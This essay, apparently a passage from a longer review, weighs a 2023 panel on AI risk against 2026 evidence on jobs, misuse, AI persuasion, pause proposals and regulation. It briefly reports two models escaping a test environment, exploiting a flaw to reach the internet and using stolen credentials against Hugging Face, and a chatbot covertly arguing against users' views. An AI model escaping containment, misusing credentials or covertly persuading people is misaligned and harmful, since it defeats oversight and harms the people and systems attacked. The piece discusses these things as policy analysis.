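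Few other workers have this much protection. No insurer requires a licensed human to write an advertisement or answer a billing query. Hinton's example of an inelastic job is call-centre work, where he expects AI to replace everyone. His interviewer objected that companies now let AI handle password resets and give their staff longer, more useful calls with the remaining customers. This resembles what happened in radiology, but it saves the jobs only if the longer calls fill the hours that password resets used to take.

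### What the employment figures showed in 2026

Hinton still expects heavy job losses. In November 2025 he told the US senator Bernie Sanders that many people thought "massive unemployment" was very likely (Fore, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right*). He thought AI would create some jobs, but not nearly as many as it removed. He also argued that companies were investing roughly a trillion dollars in data centres and chips, and that one of the main ways to recover the money would be to sell AI that does people's work more cheaply. Some investors may hope for this, but they could also profit from tools that make employees more productive. A month later, Quartz reported, he told CNN that AI could already replace call centre jobs and would be able to replace "many other jobs" in 2026.

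The mass layoffs did not come that year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that the bank Goldman Sachs considers them delayed, not cancelled. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports that Goldman counts 208,000 US layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, with only about 1,200 in October 2026. That averages about 5,000 a month, while US employers ordinarily lay off or discharge around 1.7 million people a month. The most affected fields are marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology.

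The count could be too high or too low. Faisal (2026) points out in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* that Goldman has not shown how it decides which cuts to include. A company may blame AI for cuts it wanted to make anyway, and a count of layoffs misses people who were never hired. The second problem is probably more important. Faisal cites an August 2026 study by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. If that estimate is right, the damage so far is mostly to people trying to enter these occupations.

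Goldman found that people who lose a job exposed to AI take about five weeks longer to find another, and that those aged 35 and over fare worst, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026). Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports 319,000 construction jobs building data centres. These jobs outnumber the layoffs, but a dismissed graphic designer is unlikely to get one, and many will end when the buildings are finished.

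None of this refutes Hinton, who gave Sanders no unemployment rate or date and compared looking ten years ahead to driving in fog. But it fits Domingos's view that the pace depends on people's ability to use AI. Goldman forecasts that AI could displace one worker in 11 and that companies will probably wait for a recession to make the cuts, as they have with earlier kinds of automation, according to Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026). If they do wait, a calm year for jobs in a growing economy is weak evidence about what comes later.

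### Malicious use

Harris told Paikin that the danger of people using AI to do harm would grow as the systems became more powerful. He said that China had already used powerful AI to interfere in Taiwan's elections, and that people who could not code had already used AI to produce malware.

The first example looks premature. Harris named no source for it in the Rotman School of Management transcript. Microsoft's threat analysts reported in April 2024 that Taiwan's presidential election that January, eight months after the panel, was the first time they had seen a state use AI-generated content to try to influence a foreign election. A group linked to the Chinese government had posted what was probably fake audio of Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics company Foxconn, endorsing a candidate after Gou had dropped out of the race. YouTube acted before the clips reached many people, and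 Lai Ching-te, the candidate Beijing most opposed, won. Microsoft may have missed an earlier case. China had also spread propaganda in Taiwan before 2023, but Harris's claim was about AI.

His malware example has better support. In January 2023 the security company Check Point reported that a member of a criminal forum had posted an encryption tool. He said it was the first script he had ever written and that OpenAI had helped him finish it. Check Point warned that someone could easily turn the tool into ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

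Domingos, who had dismissed the fear of extinction, agreed with Harris about malicious use. He called it "the real risk we need to be talking about" and said society would need "AI cops" to deal with AI criminals. He also worried about totalitarian regimes using AI. Hadfield accepted the danger of malicious use too, so it was the one threat all three guests took seriously.

### False material and its effect

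When Hinton left Google, he told the New York Times he feared that the average person would "not be able to know what is true anymore" because of a flood of false photos, videos and text. He told PBS that fake videos were as serious a threat as counterfeit money, and that governments should punish people who did not label them. He expected such a law to be hard to pass because "some politicians would like to lose democracy".

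He cited the Brexit vote as proof that fake news already worked, saying it was "fairly clear" that organizations like Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had affected it. But the UK's Information Commissioner had concluded in 2020 that the company took no part in the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries. He also said that manipulation of Facebook had affected the 2016 US election. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) tested a similar claim about Twitter and found no meaningful relationship between seeing posts from Russia's influence campaign and changes in people's attitudes or voting.

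The same distinction matters for the US midterm elections of November 2026. Political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to a count reported by Nieman Lab. About 90 per cent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. Hinton had wanted labels, but Fortune reported that more than 70 per cent of these videos carried no disclosure that AI was used.

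But the spending total covers advertisements that used AI in place of stock footage as well as deepfakes, such as an invented monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. It therefore overstates the amount of fakery, and it can't show whether any voter changed their mind.

Experiments on persuasion come closer to answering that. On *Canada Files*, Hinton described a paper in which GPT-4, given access to a person's Facebook page, was much better than a human at persuading that person. He probably meant a 900-person experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, though they gave GPT-4 a few facts such as age, sex and political affiliation, not a Facebook page. When GPT-4 and the human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64 per cent of the time.

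Later results are stronger. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. That November, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla reported an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot secretly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

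Hinton was right that AI would be very persuasive, but the large effects came from conversation, not from fake pictures or recordings. A campaign, unlike an experiment, can't guarantee that people will pay attention to the chatbot, and opinions on one economic policy may be easier to shift than loyalty to a party. Labels on fake videos would not reduce this kind of influence, since the people the chatbot influenced most knew it was trying to persuade them.

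## Should AI be paused or regulated, and how?

The pause letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and to use that time to agree on safety rules that independent experts could check. If the laboratories refused to stop, it called on governments to make them.

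Paikin opened the May 2023 panel by reading part of the letter aloud, including its warning of an "out-of-control race" between laboratories. According to the Rotman School of Management transcript, he introduced it as a call for "a six-month pause on AI development". That description was too broad, because the letter said the pause would not apply to AI development in general.

### Does a delay cost lives?

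Pedro Domingos called the letter "a piece of hysteria" and said AI was not moving fast enough. If AI was going to cure cancer, he asked, did people want the cure years from now or yesterday? He was more afraid of needless restrictions than of extinction.

Gillian Hadfield agreed with him about the benefits. She said she had signed the letter because she wanted to start a public discussion, not because she thought progress had to stop, and she did not believe people were "on a precipice". She objected that private laboratories were choosing when to release a system, to whom and with what limits, and she wanted the public to make those choices democratically. This is an odd reason to sign a demand for a halt, but the letter did start the kind of discussion she wanted, and she was soon talking about it on television.

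Domingos's objection can be measured in lives. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so if a pause delayed a complete cure by six months, about 5 million more people would die. In a world of about 8 billion people, a pause would save as many lives as were lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by 5 million in 8 billion, or one in 1,600. That is a small reduction compared with Hinton's estimates of the risk. But a pause might not lower the risk at all, because the same companies could resume the same work six months later.

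The pause would also have done less harm than Domingos suggested, because it would not have applied to specialized medical AI. His argument is stronger now that general-purpose models contribute to research, as Claude did with the enzyme system. Nobody tested either side's view in 2023. Toronto Life reported that thousands of people signed the letter but no one halted their work.

### Why Hinton did not sign

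Hinton was not among the signatories. He told the New York Times that he had not wanted to criticize Google or other companies publicly until he resigned. He also disagreed with the proposal, and told CNN that if people in America stopped, people in China would not. He had no alternative to offer. Three days before the panel, *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) quoted him as saying that with climate change, people know they have to stop burning carbon, but with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do".

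He explained his view more fully that November to Joshua Rothman of The New Yorker, in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*. He thought it "not unreasonable" to say that people would be better off without AI, but was sure they would not give it up, because it is too useful in medicine and autonomous weapons offer too great a military advantage. No single nation could stop it, because nations compete. A powerful world government might be able to stop it, "if the UN really worked", though he doubted even that.

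This was a prediction about what people will do, and it left him free to sign statements about what they should do:

- In May 2023, weeks after the panel, he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It proposed no policy.
- In October 2023, he and 23 other experts, including Hadfield, published recommendations to companies and governments.
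- In September 2025, he joined more than 200 people who wanted an international agreement on "red lines" for AI, according to The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm*. Their examples included a ban on giving AI command of nuclear weapons. SpaceDaily reported that they wanted the bans in place by the end of 2026, a deadline governments look set to miss.
- In October 2025, he signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. About 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety covered it in its newsletter.
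- On 13 October 2026, he and Yoshua Bengio joined about 400 scientists who want a new international organization. It would write standards for containing models capable of hacking and keep a record of any escapes, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

The October 2025 statement is the hardest to reconcile with his 2023 position, because his objection about China also applies to a ban on superintelligence. The ban would at least leave existing AI alone, so people could keep the medical uses that he thinks make AI unstoppable. He also seems to have become more willing to ask for things he does not expect to get. In September 2026 he told ABC Radio in Australia that building systems more intelligent than people before anyone knows how to control them would be foolish (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). Three weeks later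 he said in another interview that AI would not stop.

A person can hold both views. But nobody knows how much training will produce superintelligence, so a ban would have to stop companies well short of it. The ban would therefore restrict much the same work as the pause the letter called for, and for longer.

### Regulating AI or only its uses

Hadfield responded to the cancer example by saying that medical research has rules. Researchers run clinical trials, and governments decide which treatments to allow. Hadfield said AI had developed faster than any rules of that kind.

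Domingos thought the comparison with drug approval was mistaken. He said drug approval was itself "costing lives" and that regulating AI was more like regulating quantum mechanics or mechanical engineering. He was happy for governments to regulate cars, planes, nuclear power and specific applications of AI, but said that "regulating AI itself doesn't make sense".

Domingos's comparison to quantum mechanics is a good argument against regulating research on neural networks, but a poor one against regulating a particular model that a company wants to release, because a model like GPT-4 is a product rather than a body of knowledge. Governments certify each new airliner design before it carries passengers, even though they do not regulate aerodynamics.

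Regulating AI by its uses would require the existing authorities for medicine, finance and employment to learn enough about AI to judge it, though they have the advantage of already knowing what harm looks like in their own fields. The approach is weakest when the harm comes before anyone has chosen a use. Fortune (2026) reports that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began inside OpenAI, where two models broke out of a test environment, found an unknown flaw that let them reach the internet, and used stolen credentials. One was an unreleased research system, so it had no application for a regulator to inspect.

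Domingos also said that the best way to make AI safe was to give it to everybody, so that everybody could find the bugs. This works for faults that users notice and report, but it works badly for abilities that help criminals, because criminals would have access too. Domingos himself considered malicious use the real risk.

He also proposed that governments should have their own AI to deal with the AIs of companies like Google and Amazon, since no fixed set of rules could keep up. Hadfield agreed that people would need AI to regulate AI, and wanted a competitive industry to supply it. But the government's system would have to be about as capable as the systems it was checking, and the most likely sellers are the companies that make those systems. An interviewer put a similar idea to Hinton in October 2026. 虎嗅网 reports that he agreed AI could help test and monitor other AI, but thought people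 should not let it decide which risks to accept.

### Hadfield's register

Hadfield said it had taken 50 years to build the rules for cars, and that AI was spreading too fast for governments to wait and see again. She proposed starting with a national register. Companies would tell the government, in confidence, what large models they had and how they had trained them. She pointed out that every corporation already gives the government an address and the name of a responsible person, and that drivers register their cars, but said that "right now we don't have that kind of visibility into AIs."

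A register would tell officials whom to contact if a training method or an ability turned out to be dangerous, though it would not make any model safe. To run one, a government would need a legal definition of which models must be registered, staff who understand what companies send them, and penalties for companies that leave things out.

The comparison with cars is also the weakest part of the plan. Unlike a car, a model can keep changing as its developer retrains it, and once a company publishes the weights, anyone in any country can copy and modify it. A Canadian register would miss most of the leading models unless it covered foreign developers. Keeping entries confidential would protect trade secrets but prevent outside researchers from spotting false or incomplete ones.

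Even so, registration was the panel's most widely shared idea. The October 2023 recommendations that Hinton and Hadfield signed included a registry of large AI systems. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, a group of scientists from China and the West proposed model registration in 2024 as part of a minimal set of safety measures.

### Harris on computing power and audits

Paikin gave the last word to Jérémie Harris, who said the most advanced AI needed computing budgets in the hundreds of millions of dollars, which gave governments "counter-proliferation levers", or ways to keep a dangerous technology from spreading. Few organizations can afford such a budget, and a large data centre is much harder to hide than software. To use these levers, governments would have to track sales of advanced chips, make companies report their largest training runs, and get the countries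 that make the chips to cooperate.

Limits on computing power could delay the first model with a dangerous ability, but would do less to stop later imitations, because any given ability gets cheaper. One reason is distillation, a technique that Hinton helped to develop and explained again in October 2026. A large model gives a probability to every possible answer, and engineers train a small model to match all of those probabilities, not just the top answer. The small model gains much of the large one's skill for far less money.

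Harris also praised OpenAI for inviting outsiders to audit its models for power-seeking and malicious abilities, and wanted other companies to do the same. In audits like this, the company chooses the auditors, decides what they see, and can stop inviting them. The team at the Alignment Research Center that tested GPT-4 later became METR, an independent evaluator. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. This arrangement goes much further than what Harris could point to in 2023, but it is still voluntary for the company.

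### Hinton's proposals

Hinton's case for regulation began with company law. According to Fortune (2023), he thought Google had behaved as responsibly as anyone could expect under capitalism, but said it was "legally obliged to maximize utility for its shareholders", not for everyone. His proposals became more specific over the next three years.

The October 2023 recommendations were that the leading AI companies spend a third of their research and development budgets on making their systems safe and ethical, and that governments require reports of dangerous behaviour and protect whistleblowers. A spending target is easy to check, but a company could meet it by counting work that does little for safety, such as making its chatbot more polite.

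In the summer of 2024, Hinton said in CTV News' *AI regulation 'a start,' needs to 'have teeth'* that regulation needed to "have teeth". He wanted governments to make big companies investigate how AI might try to escape control, and to do so before AI became more intelligent than people. That December, he told BBC radio that only government regulation could force the companies to do more safety research, according to *‘Godfather of AI’ Demands Strict Regulations*. By April 2025, Fortune reported, he was complaining that the companies were lobbying for less regulation when there was already "hardly any".

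A year later, Hinton told a conference in Geneva that unregulated AI was like a fast car with no steering wheel, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Unregulated AI like speeding with no steering wheel* (2026). On The Agenda, Domingos had compared the steering wheel to the objective function, which engineers choose. Hinton wanted governments to have some control over AI.

He made his most demanding proposal on 6 October 2026 on Nayeema Raza's podcast, Smart Girl Dumb Questions. He said that a company can't just invent a drug and sell it, but has to convince the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which takes a lot of work and about a billion dollars. He thought AI should face at least that requirement. These remarks come from 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a report in Chinese, so his exact English words may differ. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) also describes the proposal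 as an FDA-style approval system.

虎嗅网 reports that Hinton came across the idea at a private briefing for US senators. This was probably the 16 September briefing led by Bernie Sanders, where Hinton spoke, according to KUAR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026). The idea is close to the comparison Hadfield made on The Agenda more than three years earlier, and Domingos's reply about the downsides of delay fully applies to it.

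At present, a company can release a model and leave the public to discover the harm. Hinton's proposal would shift the burden of proof to the company, which would have to show independent assessors that the model was safe enough before releasing it. But there is no test for loss of control comparable to a drug trial, which can compare patients who take the drug with patients who don't. In 2023, Rothman suggested to Hinton that even if a law banned AI that can go wrong, nobody would know how to comply. "Exactly," Hinton said. Unless that changes, a regulator would have to reject every frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) or accept evidence much weaker than proof.

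Approval before release may also come too late. Hinton told Raza that a model does nothing while it is a stored file, and that the danger starts when a company runs it to test it. The models that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time. The containment standards in the letter he signed a week later would cover testing, so requiring both containment and approval would work better than requiring either alone.

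### What lawmakers have passed

Canada received the most direct advice from Hinton but has passed the least AI legislation. In 2023 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau invited him to dinner in Toronto, and they talked for two and a half hours. The government then issued a voluntary code that asked companies to manage risks, publish information about their systems and keep humans in oversight, Toronto Life reported. The government hoped to make such rules compulsory through the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, but the bill died when Trudeau had Parliament prorogued in January 2025. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that May, said he would put less emphasis on regulation.

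American states have gone further. Hinton supported an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, in 2025. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and, for the Illinois audits, on *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | In force | Main duties of large frontier developers |
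|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Register with the state, publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

New York has already opened its registration, which covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Hadfield compared her register to those for corporations and cars, but New York's resembles only the corporate one. The state will know which companies develop frontier models, but registration does not give officials an inventory of each company's models or an account of how it trained them. The revenue threshold also lets a small company with a dangerous model stay off the list.

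Illinois has made a version of Harris's audits compulsory, and the incident reports and whistleblower protections match what Hinton and his co-signatories wanted in 2023. The penalties are small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the smallest covered company's revenue. None of the three laws requires a developer to prove that a model is safe before releasing it.

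The US government came closer to that in June 2026, when it used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established rules to follow, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the episode showed that Washington needed something sturdier. By that summer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted an agency like the one that regulates American aviation, with the power to block unsafe models. Hinton would propose much the same power in October.

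### The calls of 2026 to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support work on ways to pace AI development. According to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to them for Fortune, many of them did not want a pause but wanted one to be possible later.

Amodei went further on 12 September, writing that "we must slow the pace" of improvement in AI models. CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon agreed. Wood describes three steps in Amodei's plan. Anthropic would admit outside evaluators, leading companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and governments would then seek coordination with authoritarian states. Hinton gave the plan an A and gave Amodei an A+ for his courage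 in proposing it publicly.

The first step requires only a company's consent. The second requires competitors to cooperate without breaking antitrust law, and the third requires rival governments to trust each other or verify compliance. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that one expert thought this could be harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear treaties. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from outside a data centre whether it is training a new model or running an old one. Any such agreement would need something like Harris's tracking of computing power and Hadfield's disclosures about training.

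In November 2026, Kennedy placed Hinton in the "slow it down, fast" camp. He told her he was glad that Anthropic warned people of the dangers, but he was not convinced that the risk of China getting there first justified the company pressing on. In 2023, he had cited Chinese competition as a reason a pause would not happen, and he still does not expect AI development to stop.
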